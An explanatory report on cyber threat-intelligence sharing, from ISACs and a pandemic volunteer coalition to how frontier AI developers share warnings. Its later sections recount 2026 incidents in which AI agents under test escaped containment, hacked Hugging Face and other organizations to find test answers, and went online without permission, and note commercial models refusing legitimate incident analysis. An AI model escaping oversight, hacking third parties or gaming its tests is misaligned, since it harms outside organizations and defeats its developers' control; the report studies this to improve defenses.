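In 2020 researchers had an unusual chance to answer most of these questions for one large group. On March 19, a week after the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, Joshua Saxe of the security company Sophos founded the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition to fight criminals exploiting the crisis, for example with fake health websites. Anyone could join its Slack workspace, and its blocklist of malicious websites was free for anyone to use. Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues joined openly as researchers, tracked what the group produced, and published their findings in *Helping hands* (2022).

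Many sharing groups limit free-riding by giving their data only to members who contribute or pay. The coalition instead relied on goodwill during an emergency. It had 1,500 members within a week and more than 4,000 after three months, including people from security companies, banks, hospitals and police forces.

By July the coalition had admitted 738 people to the group where members submitted indicators, but only 47 had submitted any. Ten people made 90% of the contributions. Active contributors were about 1% of the membership, not counting members who posted warnings only in the chat or helped in other ways. In PhishTank, an older volunteer project that collects fake login pages, ten people similarly made about 70% of the submissions.

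The organizers also had to decide which submissions to believe. Volunteers checked them by hand at first. The coalition then automated the work with VirusTotal, a service that runs a file or website through dozens of security companies' scanners. The coalition added a site to the blocklist if ten or more scanners flagged it as malicious and dropped it if fewer than four did. Volunteers were supposed to review the rest.

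This kept mistakes rare, but it meant the coalition could hardly warn anyone about sites that existing scanners had missed, which was its purpose. Only 23 of VirusTotal's 84 scanners recognized more than 5% of the sites on the list, so a threshold of ten meant that nearly half of the useful scanners already had to recognize a site. Just 5% of the sites that members submitted reached the list, and they made up about 1% of it. Most of the other sites on the list came from security companies.

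Bouwman and colleagues visited 250 sites within four hours of each being listed. They found five with visible pandemic-related abuse, 21 with other abuse and three that were legitimate. Most of the rest were already offline. A pandemic blocklist from the security company DomainTools contained about three times as much pandemic-related abuse, but 13% of its sites were legitimate, including a Wuhan welding supplier's.

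To find out whether the coalition's list was early enough to matter, the researchers checked when the companies that manage website names had disabled each site's name and when Google Safe Browsing, which supplies the warnings that major browsers show, had flagged the site.

| | All listed sites | Sites with pandemic words in their names |
|---|---|---|
| Number listed by July 1, 2020 | 46,832 | 1,229 |
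| Other defenders acted first | 58.4% | 25.1% |
| Coalition was earlier, or nobody else acted | 41.6% (about 19,500) | 74.9% (about 920) |
| Google flagged the site at some point | 60.6% | 24.6% |

The coalition added most, proportionally, on pandemic-themed sites, the threat it was set up to fight, but these were under 3% of its list. More sites had "whatsapp" in their names than had any pandemic word. The keyword count misses sites that used the pandemic only in their text or in the e-mails that led people to them.

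The 41.6% probably overstates what a well-equipped company gained. Nearly all the listed sites had already set off several scanners, so customers of those scanners may have had protection even if Google and the website registries had done nothing. The list was worth more to people without scanners. Quad9, a free service that stops its users from reaching malicious sites, was blocking as little as 30% of the listed sites before it adopted the list in May 2020, and almost all of them afterward. This is good evidence that somebody acted on the data, though it does not show how many users would otherwise have visited the sites.

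It is also unclear how much the coalition missed, because the answer depends on how many scanners must flag a site before it counts as malicious. Bouwman and colleagues found about 3 million sites with pandemic words in their names. The coalition's list included 535 of the 610 sites that ten or more scanners flagged, but only a small share of the 188,000 that at least one scanner flagged. A single company's scanner accounted for most of the 188,000, and some of its warnings may have been wrong.

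The volunteers quickly lost energy. A tool that let all members help check submissions arrived on June 11, more than two months after activity peaked, and by July the public channels had fewer than ten posts a day. A volunteer's account published by DomainTools describes a chaotic first week in which people posted indicators all over Slack and others struggled to find them. Sophos' *Lessons learned from building a 4000 member cybersecurity volunteer organization* (2020) reports that the organizers had appointed people to lead each kind of work, but Saxe later said they lacked "the right organizational machinery".

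An ISAC's paid staff supply some of that machinery, and its members are not anonymous, so the coalition's results don't transfer directly, but the lesson about checking still applies. A center that shares only what commercial scanners confirm will mostly give its members information they could have bought elsewhere. If it shares everything, as AIS does, members have to find the mistakes themselves.

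### Why two feeds rarely match

The coalition was right that existing defenses have gaps. *Reading the Tea Leaves* (Li, Dunn and colleagues, 2019) compared 47 feeds of hostile internet addresses and eight feeds of file hashes, mostly with data from December 2017 to July 2018. Some feeds were public, some were commercial, and others came from companies that shared data through a Facebook platform.

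They defined six measures. *Volume* is the number of indicators in a feed. *Differential contribution* is the share of feed A that is missing from feed B:

|A \ B| / |A|

If feed A has 200 addresses and feed B has 150 of them, a quarter of A would be new to a firm that already has B. *Exclusive contribution* is the share of a feed's entries that appear in no other feed. *Latency* is how long after the first feed another feed lists the same indicator. *Accuracy* is the share of a feed's entries that belong in it. *Coverage* is the share of all the entries that belong in a feed that it contains.

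The feeds overlapped little. Among addresses that scan the internet for vulnerable computers, 73% appeared in only one feed. The share was 88% for addresses that try to guess passwords and over 97% for the other four categories, which included spam and malicious software. The pattern was much the same in data from 2016.

Low overlap is a good argument for pooling feeds, since each contains something the others lack, but the pool can still be small compared with the threat. To test coverage, Li and colleagues used a network telescope, a block of more than 16 million mostly unused internet addresses that the University of California, San Diego monitors. Ordinary users have little reason to contact these addresses, so repeated attempts usually come from a scanner. Over three months the telescope recorded about 20.7 million scanning addresses, and the feeds that track scanners together contained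 fewer than 2% of them. Even among scanners that probed more than 10,000 addresses in a day, the feeds contained only about 10%.

Most of these feeds typically listed a scanner one to three days after the telescope first detected it. Missing most scanning may not matter much, because it is so common and seldom does damage by itself. Missing the servers that control ransomware would matter far more, but researchers have no equivalent of the telescope for detecting those.

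Accuracy was a problem too. Of the 47 address feeds, 21 listed addresses belonging to popular websites, including GitHub, Dropbox and Bing. An employer that automatically blocked every address on those feeds might have cut its staff off from tools they use every day.

Expensive data had the same gaps. The biggest vendors charged roughly $100,000 to $650,000 a year. Vendors forbid customers to pass their data on, so *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) used data obtained through a co-author who worked as an intern at a customer of two leading vendors. For the 22 groups of attackers that both vendors tracked, on average only 2.5% to 4.0% of a group's indicators appeared in both vendors' data, depending on the type of indicator. When both listed an indicator, the slower vendor was more than a month behind on average, though that figure is based on just 44 cases.

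The overlap between two vendors' lists gives a rough idea of how much each vendor misses. Over five months of 2018, the second vendor listed 13% of the first vendor's indicators, while the first listed 1.3% of the second's. If each had seen a random sample of everything the attackers used, the second would have seen about 13% of it and the first about 1%. These estimates are only suggestive, because vendors learn much of what they know from their own customers' networks, which are not a random sample. But a customer that bought both services would probably still have missed a great deal.

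*Sharing cyber threat intelligence* (Jin, Kim and colleagues, 2024) examined 10.4 million records in STIX, the format that FS-ISAC and AIS use. The records were collected from ten open sources between October 2014 and April 2023. Removing duplicates left about 6.4 million, or roughly 2,000 a day. By comparison, the AV-TEST Institute, which tests security software, registers more than 450,000 new malicious or unwanted programs every day.

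How quickly the sources shared an indicator depended on its type. They shared 72% of malicious web addresses on or before the day the addresses reached VirusTotal. File hashes took much longer. The hash of an early sample of WannaCry, the ransomware that spread around the world in 2017, took 96 days to appear in one source and 109 in another, long after the outbreak.

Jin and colleagues also found that the records were less useful to software than the format allows. STIX can describe an attacker's methods and include rules for detecting them, but over 90% of the records were simple indicators. Only 0.09% of the indicators in the older version of the format included a detection rule. Of the records that were supposed to name an attacker, 19% gave the name of a malicious program or a technique instead.

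These results don't settle what an ISAC's data is worth, because Jin and colleagues left out closed and paid communities. Members may submit better information when they know who will receive it. The closest evidence from inside a center is the Multi-State center's finding that very little of the data it dropped after its 2024 review was both unique and fit to share.

### What the people who use the data want

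The 14 security professionals whom Bouwman and colleagues interviewed in 2019 worried more about wasted time than about missed threats, which researchers usually count as failures. All worked for organizations, mostly in the Netherlands, that bought threat intelligence. The head of one security team said a commercial feed had negative value because his analysts spent so much time on its false alarms. An analyst at a bank said his team filtered and tended to ignore e-mails from a trusted sharing community because there were so many, but was likely to read what another source sent twice a year.

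This is a reasonable way to run a small team, and it suits the invented bank, which would prefer the 20 relevant indicators to the 1,000. But a user who judges a source by its false alarms will not notice the attacks it misses. Bouwman and colleagues point out that vendors may not know what they miss, since nobody has a complete list of what an attacker used.

When one bank faced an advanced attacker, it tested four vendors by asking each separately what it knew and comparing the answers with what the bank could see on its own network. One vendor knew nothing, one was wrong and two were right. After a few more rounds, the bank chose the two that had been right. A member could test its ISAC in a similar way by recording for a few months which alerts were new to it and which ones it used.

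### Do members suffer fewer breaches?

None of these four studies was designed to measure whether joining an ISAC makes breaches rarer or cheaper, which is what a company's board would want to know. Comparing members with non-members, the obvious method, could easily give a misleading answer.

Better-defended firms are more likely to join a center. Suppose that 4% of firms with a security team suffer a serious breach each year, and 10% of firms without one, whether or not they belong to a center. If 80% of members have a security team but only 30% of non-members do, then 5.2% of members and 8.2% of non-members will suffer a breach. The members' breach rate would be over a third lower even though membership had no effect.

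Other errors understate the value of membership. Members may discover breaches that non-members never notice, which makes membership appear to increase breaches. Non-members also benefit when members shut down an attack, so comparing the two groups understates the center's total benefit. And if Gordon and colleagues are right that firms spend less on security when others share with them, members could gain by saving money while suffering just as many breaches.

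Serious breaches are also so rare that a small improvement is hard to detect. If a center cut its members' yearly risk from 5% to 4%, a one-year study would need about 6,700 members and as many similar non-members to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. FS-ISAC has about 5,000 member firms, too few for such a study.

The changes at the Multi-State center allow a better comparison because many towns did not choose whether to belong. Washington State's departure cut off its local bodies, while Texas bought membership for thousands that had never joined. Researchers could compare outcomes in such towns before and after the change with those in similar towns whose status stayed the same. There would probably still be too few breaches to compare, but researchers could measure something more common, such as how long known flaws remain unfixed on equipment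 visible from the internet. Health-ISAC could similarly check whether organizations that receive its targeted alerts fix their equipment sooner than those it has not yet warned.

### The missing official measures

The US government has encouraged sharing since 1998 but has not settled on a way to tell whether it works. In September 2023 GAO recommended that the White House's cybersecurity office choose outcome measures for the sharing programs in the national cybersecurity strategy. The office accepted the finding but not the recommendation. It said validated measures of this kind were lacking and would take years to develop, MeriTalk reported.

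The office has a point, given how hard it is to link sharing to breaches. But some useful measures are much simpler. An agency could publish how long it takes to warn those at risk after it learns of a threat. One of the government's partners told GAO that the FBI had briefed it on a threat about five months after the threat came to light.

GAO also recommended that CISA assess whether the government has the right mix of central and sector-specific sharing. CISA had planned to consider whether it needed new methods, but not whether to retire old ones. Without that second review, an agency can easily end up with several channels carrying the same warnings.

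The reviews that Congress required under the 2015 Act mostly concern compliance. *The Department of Energy Took Actions Necessary* (2026), a report by the department's inspector general, covers whether the department's policies, procedures and guidelines were sufficient. It was part of the Intelligence Community Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act*. GAO noted in 2025 that earlier joint reviews had estimated how many indicators agencies shared and listed long-standing barriers to sharing. Neither compliance nor the number of indicators shared shows whether sharing stopped any attacks.

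### Calls, trust and crises

The usual reply to these measurements is that indicators are the least important thing a center provides. Members also get colleagues they can call, and in a crisis those contacts may matter more than any list of indicators. Bouwman and colleagues also suggested that the network of peers the coalition brought together at short notice may have been an important part of its value. They did not analyze members' conversations because the coalition's code of conduct kept those confidential, and they could not see private messages that may have led to takedowns or arrests.

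The 2019 interviews give this some support. The head of threat intelligence at an oil and gas company said of its network with other firms in the sector that "we quite often get the information earlier there" than from paid vendors. A bank analyst said the drawback is that a colleague at another bank has time to send only some indicators or a short note, while a vendor sends a finished report. Eight of the 14 described asking a vendor's analysts questions as an important part of the service, and one customer's contract included half of an analyst's time.

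T-Mobile's work on SIM boxes is a better example, because no carrier could see the whole operation alone. A feed could not have solved that problem until someone had worked out what to look for. The Swiss survey also fits the argument, since managers who expected help in return shared more.

But this evidence is mostly examples and opinions. Chi (2024) surveyed threat analysts about the value of their professional contacts for *CTI Networking Report 2024*, following up a survey from two years earlier. A security company published the survey, and people who invest time in such contacts are likely to think well of them. The coalition's rapid decline also suggests that goodwill fades once the emergency feels less urgent, unless someone is assigned to maintain the group.

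Centers could measure this part of their work without exposing anyone's secrets. Turnout for the Multi-State center's call about Iran in March 2026 shows that members wanted information but not that they used it. One of the analysts interviewed in 2019 judged his team's reports by asking the people who received them, "Was this useful? Did this aid your decision?" A center could ask members those questions a week after each call, and also ask what they had changed as a result. Some members would answer out of politeness, but a list of specific changes would be much better evidence than attendance.

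## How frontier AI developers share warnings now

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the limit of current capability, had no ISAC of their own as of early 2026. The closest equivalent is the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and that Amazon and Meta later joined. In March 2025 all six agreed to share certain warnings about their models. Like members of a sector center, they compete with one another and promise confidentiality. But there are only six, and outsiders know much less about how their arrangement works than about FS-ISAC's.

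### What the six companies agreed to share

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* of March 28, 2025, the Forum spent about a year settling the agreement's terms with its members' experts and lawyers. Sharing is voluntary and covers three kinds of information. The examples below are invented.

| Category | What it covers | Example |
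|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | Ways to get around a model's safeguards or corrupt it, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules) and poisoned training data | A way of asking that gets several companies' chatbots to answer dangerous questions about viruses |
| Threats | Attempts to gain unauthorized access to a frontier model or to manipulate it, including who is responsible | Internet addresses that somebody used while trying to steal a model |
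| Capabilities of concern | Abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make weapons, hacking or acting autonomously | Tests in which an unreleased model breaks into a well-defended network without help |

The first two categories resemble what banks share. A jailbreak that works on one company's model may well work on others, so a report of it is useful to rivals. The third category, dangerous abilities, is closer to a carmaker's report of a flaw in its own design. Such a report may also reveal how far the developer's unreleased models have advanced.

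The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) lists nine purposes for which recipients may use what they learn, all of which must serve safety or security. They include detecting threats, testing models, improving safeguards and fixing weaknesses in a company's own systems. Another is creating training data to close known safety gaps. A company could therefore train a model on material derived from a rival's collection of jailbreaks, and the rival could not easily check that only the model's safety had improved. Banks have less incentive to misuse shared information for commercial gain, because a list of hostile addresses does not help a bank win customers.

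### How a warning reaches the other five

The Forum has described a trial it ran before the companies signed. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on threats it had found, the Forum arranged for researchers at the other companies to hear about them. In May 2026 it said it brings together the teams that build defenses against the relevant risks. Warnings therefore seem to pass between specialists, whom the Forum's staff connect. With six companies, the Forum has little need for the tiers and mailing lists that FS-ISAC uses for thousands.

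The Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* lists three public documents about the agreement, none of which includes the agreement's text or anything like FS-ISAC's operating rules. They do not explain whether staff check a report before passing it on, how quickly it reaches other members, whether the sender can stay anonymous, or what happens to a company that misuses a report or never sends one. Anonymity would probably achieve little anyway, because with only six members, a detailed account of one model's weakness would usually identify its maker.

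The Frontier Model Forum has published one scheme that resembles the Traffic Light Protocol. In March 2025 it proposed sorting the results of biological risk tests into three tiers: results for the public, results for trusted experts, and results a company should keep to itself. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) describes this as preliminary thinking and does not connect it to the sharing agreement.

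Only member companies may receive the information, although the Forum's founding mandate also included sharing with governments and other interested parties. In its February 2026 *Progress Update*, the Forum announced plans for a pilot with non-member companies, starting with other frontier developers. In May it was still working on that expansion and exploring what it could appropriately share with governments.

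### Who pays and who governs

*Our mission* explains that members' fees fund the Forum. Its revenue was $2 million in fiscal year 2024 and $3 million in 2025. If fees made up all of the 2025 revenue, the six members paid an average of $500,000 each. In 2024, FS-ISAC took in about 17 times as much as the Forum. The Forum's budget also has to cover its guides to good practice in biological safety, security and risk management, and the annual report does not separate out spending on information sharing. The six members are large companies that can do much of the work with their own staff, but the Forum could not run anything like the Multi-State center's round-the-clock operations room on this budget.

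Executive director Chris Meserole leads the Forum, and a board with one representative from each company oversees it. Most of the board members listed in the annual report work on policy. For example, OpenAI's was its head of national security policy, and Anthropic's was its head of global affairs. The carriers' new center, by contrast, put its members' security chiefs in charge. Policy executives make sense for a body that also develops standards, but they would probably not be the first to hear of an intrusion.

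To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, has a record of attention to safety and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. The safety requirement presumably helps members trust one another, but it also keeps out developers with strong models and few precautions, and these may have the most incidents to report.

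### What members have shared

The Forum confirms that sharing has taken place but gives little detail. Its February 2026 update mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety procedures. The Forum also used shared information to write guidance, with test data, on how models should respond to questions about biology and computer security that could serve good or harmful ends. In May it reported "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms". It did not describe these improvements or say how many reports were sent, how many companies sent them, or how long warnings took to arrive.

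On April 6, 2026, Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* reported the most specific known use of the Forum. Citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, it said the three companies were using the Forum to help one another detect distillation attacks, which copy a model through its answers. Each company can see only the accounts on its own service, so a copier who spreads requests among several may look harmless to each of them. The carriers faced a similar problem with SIM boxes.

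This case also shows that sharing is easier when the incentives are good. A company that reports copying is a victim and admits no safety failure, and it has a commercial interest in stopping the copier. That commercial interest is also a complication, because the agreement restricts shared information to safety and security purposes. Semafor's *US AI firms team up in bid to counter Chinese ‘distillation’* (2026) reports that the companies worry Chinese imitations of their chatbots could threaten national security, a concern that could justify the exchange on security grounds. Outsiders cannot tell whether the exchange comes under the 2025 agreement or a separate understanding.

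In November 2026 the Forum proposed a scale for rating jailbreaks by how much they add to what a user can do, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the scale to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rank software flaws. Recipients could use the ratings to sort urgent warnings from routine ones, which participants in the government's automated exchange struggled to do.

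A scale like this might have helped in June 2026. On June 12 the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw its model Mythos 5 and a version with more safeguards, Fable 5. Anthropic disputed the decision and called the jailbreak that prompted it narrow (Hersman 2026, *Before the Next Mythos Moment*). The company restored access on June 30 after reaching an agreement with the government. With a common scale, the two sides could have argued about the same measurements, though that alone would not have settled the dispute.

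### A test: the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack computer systems. It had reduced the models' usual tendency to refuse such work and turned off some safeguards for the test, according to its public statement (OpenAI, 2026). The models got out of the closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the test's answers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do this. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

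The dates below come from the two companies and from reporting by Axios and Reuters. The Reuters material includes *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) and Engadget's summary of Reuters' reporting, *OpenAI's rogue agent went on a hacking spree that lasted days*.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees agents using an improvised message board and going online without permission |
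| June 27 | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity; staff let the test continue |
| July 11–13 | OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face, which detects and stops them |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces the attack without knowing whose model was responsible |
| July 18–19 | OpenAI staff find evidence of the escape in their own logs |
| July 20 | The two companies discuss the breach |
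| July 21 | OpenAI publicly accepts responsibility |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report |

Hugging Face detected the attack through its own monitoring. Its staff used AI to work through more than 17,000 recorded events and soon extracted indicators that other companies could search for. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) also reports that when staff first asked commercial frontier models to analyze the attack, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai that it could run on its own computers. Some frontier developers' systems therefore rejected evidence of the attack, though Hugging Face did not name the developers.

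OpenAI took about a week to learn what its models had done (Fortune, *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face*, 2026), and accounts differ on how it found out. Reuters' sources said that staff suspected their own agent only after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI told a security conference in August that it made the connection when it contacted Hugging Face about exposed login credentials it had found in its own investigation, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). In both accounts, the companies worked it out through a public announcement or direct contact, with no intermediary.

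Through a sharing center, Hugging Face could have sent its indicators to every frontier developer on July 13 and asked them to search their logs. OpenAI might then have found the evidence up to five days earlier. The attack on Hugging Face was already over, but agents were still causing problems inside OpenAI. On July 19 they used a recently published software flaw to begin an intrusion that gave them administrator access to part of OpenAI's own cloud systems, according to the company's technical report. An earlier warning might have led OpenAI to stop its tests before then. The Forum's agreement did not cover such a warning because Hugging Face was not a member.

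The signs in May and June were a better opportunity, but no center could have used it unless OpenAI had recognized the signs. On May 12 the Forum had recommended voluntary sharing for this kind of event, a near miss or early signal too minor for a formal report. About two weeks later OpenAI's team saw agents going online without permission. The company has since acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. T-Mobile's security chief described a similar problem among the carriers.

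### How rivals and governments found out

No public account shows that other developers heard about the incident before OpenAI's announcement on July 21. Several then disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic's models had hacked into three organizations during testing, one of Meta's had hacked a company, and Google's Gemini had hacked three companies in May. A single contractor, a startup called Irregular, ran the tests for all three developers, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press article. Irregular's spokesperson said Meta's incident involved a test environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier.

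This is the clearest sign that sharing warnings could have prevented an incident. Anthropic, Google and Meta all belong to the Forum and used the same contractor, Irregular. If one of them had discovered a problem with Irregular's tests in the spring and told the others, the others could have checked their own tests. But Google has not made clear when it learned what Gemini had done in May, and it confirmed the hacks only after The Wall Street Journal asked. The companies may also have warned one another privately, and the Forum's confidentiality would keep those warnings from the public.

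The Forum's categories fit these events imperfectly. Its definition of a threat covers attacks on AI models but does not mention attacks by them, so a company would have to report the behavior as a capability of concern, the category that reveals the most to rivals about its unreleased models. OpenAI explains in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first treated the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem and later as a case of misalignment, meaning that the models pursued their task in ways their developer did not intend.

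Governments learned of the attack through separate channels. Hugging Face reported it to law enforcement before its July 16 announcement, and Reuters' sources said the FBI knew before OpenAI did. OpenAI briefed the Trump administration before going public, an unnamed person told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A White House official said the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been briefed, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

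On June 18, an OpenAI agent gained access to a public Australian website for Medicare statistics, which held no personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach after a call with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and said the company had taken too long to reveal it.

OpenAI may have had no clear legal duty in the United States to tell anyone sooner. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported in September that the AI industry has no formal process for reporting incidents and that state laws do not cover what happened to Hugging Face. But the European Union requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to regulators. Disclosure can also bring legal scrutiny. The week OpenAI published its technical report, Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it, and other states had asked it to preserve documents.

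None of these public accounts describes an ISAC or the Forum taking part in the response. OpenAI named the security company CrowdStrike and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, as its outside helpers. It directly notified the maker of the software its models had exploited and the owners of other affected services. The Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, is the only established membership body known to have pooled lessons from the attack. It published its *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) on July 27, after hundreds of corporate security chiefs had reviewed it.

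OpenAI's public reports probably helped other developers more than a confidential alert would have. The technical report explains, for instance, that training may have taught the models some of this behavior by rewarding them for reaching answers through unintended methods. Any developer can check its own training for the same mistake. But the report came out more than six weeks after the attack.

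### The government's AI-ISAC

The Trump administration had promised a center a year before the incident. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, it told the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI-ISAC with the White House's cybersecurity office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models. The center would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure sectors, so it would serve banks and utilities as well as AI developers. Cybersecurity Dive noted that it would be the first US ISAC for a technology instead of a sector.

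On February 3, 2026, the plan for an AI information-sharing center was still a draft. CISA's Nick Andersen said that a memo was moving through the government, that officials were considering "a couple of different options" and that he knew of no timeline. Officials were still deciding how to divide leadership between government and industry, and they wanted to avoid duplicating what companies already had, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. Andersen hoped a good design would keep the industry from later creating a parallel group.

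Within six months of Andersen's remarks, a large group of companies had proposed an exchange of its own. Axios reported in September that the industry still lacked a formal incident process, which also suggests that the AI-ISAC was not yet providing one. The government's other new forum, ANCHOR-CI, lacks the liability protection that industry wanted.

### Two proposals from the summer of 2026

Hersman argued for an AI threat fusion center, where government and companies would combine what they know, on July 15, 2026, the day before Hugging Face announced the attack. Hersman starts with the dispute over Mythos 5, calling it a "pickup game" because the two sides had no standard process and made up rules as they went. Hersman expects biological risks to be harder to handle than computer attacks, which are common and which defenders have channels for discussing. Cases of biological misuse are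 rare, and what governments know about would-be attackers is highly classified. A developer may therefore know what its model can do but not who is trying to misuse it, while intelligence agencies may know who the would-be attackers are but not what the model can do. Three research groups have made related proposals, including the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which wants the government to designate one federal point for information on AI risks. The electricity sector's CRISP program shows that companies can benefit from classified information without seeing it, though matching network traffic to a known signature is much simpler than judging a scientist's intentions.

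Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) on August 4, 2026, to deal with failures of AI systems themselves. The Nvidia-led alliance was formed to build open-source tools for computer defense, days after OpenAI's announcement, as Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. Under the draft, companies would report incidents and near misses in confidence, notify affected organizations promptly and analyze failures together without assigning blame. The exchange could then openly publish tests, detection rules and recommended settings, and no single vendor could control its findings. In Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argued that ordinary systems for reporting software flaws do not suit AI agents,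 because there may be no flaw to patch when an agent misbehaves. He also argued that near misses would be the most valuable reports. The alliance counted more than 120 organizations in August, but it had launched without OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Cawley (2026) noted in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance*. Those three companies had some of the most useful incidents to report.

The same three companies have been planning their own body to set safety standards, which is a different job from passing on warnings. In September 2026, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that they hoped to launch it by early 2027, without government oversight.

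## Would a sector center work for frontier AI developers?

A sector center would probably help frontier AI developers warn one another about attacks on their own systems, much as FS-ISAC helps banks. It would have far more trouble getting them to report harmful behavior by their own models, and those reports mattered most in the summer of 2026. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) suggested ISACs as a rough model for sharing some information about AI capabilities with trusted parties, but left open which types of information to share. That depends on who benefits from a report and how much sending it could hurt the company.

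### Four kinds of information

Information about attacks on a developer's own systems is the easiest to share. For example, somebody might e-mail a fake login page to an engineer who has access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model for free and train its safeguards away. The same thieves have good reason to try other developers, so it helps those developers to know the sender's address and the hash of the attached file. The company that reports the attempt loses little by doing so, because it is the victim. FS-ISAC handles such reports routinely.

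A successful model theft would be harder to report than a failed attempt. Rivals would learn that a copy of the model had been stolen, and investors might too, so the company's lawyers would probably want to limit who knew. A center would mostly hear about failed attempts, but these often reveal the same indicators as successful ones.

Sharing reports of customer misuse is more delicate because they concern a person. If a developer closes the account of somebody who was trying to make a virus more contagious, that person can open an account with a rival the same day. A warning would help the rival and the public. The developer would lose little commercially by giving one, but it might break its privacy promises, and it could be sued if it accused the wrong person.

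Wrong accusations could easily outnumber right ones. Suppose a developer has 100 million users, of whom 1,000 are trying to do something seriously dangerous. Its software flags 90% of them and one in 10,000 of the other users. The list then has 900 dangerous users and about 10,000 innocent ones, so only about one name in 12 belongs on it. Many of the innocent people would probably be biologists or security researchers. They would each lose one account if only that developer acted on the list, but they would lose access to most of the leading models if six developers did.

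In the best precedents, organizations described how to recognize abuse instead of sharing lists of people. T-Mobile told other carriers how to recognize SIM boxes, and FS-ISAC described how North Korean impostors apply for jobs. AI developers could likewise share the pattern of requests that revealed a user's misuse, and each could search its own accounts for that pattern.

Some weaknesses affect many models, such as jailbreaks that work on several chatbots, poisoned data that several companies trained on, and flaws in testing software they all use. A warning helps every affected developer, but the sender reveals a hole in its own product, possibly before closing it, and gives its rivals research that it paid for. A leaked jailbreak would also do more harm than a leaked list of hostile internet addresses, because anyone with a chatbot account could try it. Carmakers face the most similar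 situation when they warn each other about a flaw in a supplier's part that several of them bought. They can usually fix the flaw more easily, though, because a developer that blocks one wording of a dangerous question may find that a slightly different wording still works.

Developers would find it hardest to share information about harmful behavior by their own models. If an agent broke out of a closed test and into another company's server, other developers would gain a great deal from a prompt account, because they may use similar training methods and the same test software. But the developer reporting it would have to disclose that its own product did the damage, what an unreleased model can do, and perhaps that its staff had missed earlier signs. Auto-ISAC has no known success with the equivalent in its industry, sharing information about a dangerous flaw in a carmaker's own design.

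### Why the developers might cooperate

There are few frontier developers, and they deal with one another constantly. A bank that never reports anything can go unnoticed among FS-ISAC's 5,000 members, but a silent member would stand out in a group of six. The others could stop sharing with it, and it would lose much of what it receives. The biggest American banks and the biggest carriers each formed a group of eight when they wanted to discuss more sensitive matters. With six members, the Frontier Model Forum is already close to the size that other industries found useful.

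Frontier developers also face the same attackers, because anyone who wants to steal or copy a leading model has only a handful of targets. A stolen or copied model would compete with all the developers, so none of them gains much when a thief succeeds against a rival.

Many of frontier developers' weaknesses also have common sources. The clearest case is Irregular, the contractor that ran tests for Anthropic, Google and Meta in which models hacked outside organizations. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, argues that sharing incidents and near misses would help developers learn faster and avoid repeating one another's mistakes. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the field, ranks information and incident sharing second in importance and sixth in cost-effectiveness. It proposes sharing a broader range of information than an ordinary ISAC does,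 including AI-specific failures that companies now mostly learn about in isolation.

Rival developers can examine each other's products, as OpenAI and Anthropic showed in 2025 when each ran its own safety tests on the other's models. They tested only models that were already public, and Felstead thinks this may be because they feared that work on unreleased ones would attract regulators. The limit matters because a warning about a model is most useful before its release.

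### What the sender stands to lose

A safety report can also give competitors commercially useful information. If a developer says that its unreleased model found and combined two unknown software flaws to escape a test, rivals learn roughly how good the model is at hacking. They may also guess which training methods produced that skill and when the company plans to release the model. Much of this information loses its commercial value once the model is public. A center could therefore ask for a short warning immediately and the full account after release, though the warning would have to leave out some details that would make it convincing.

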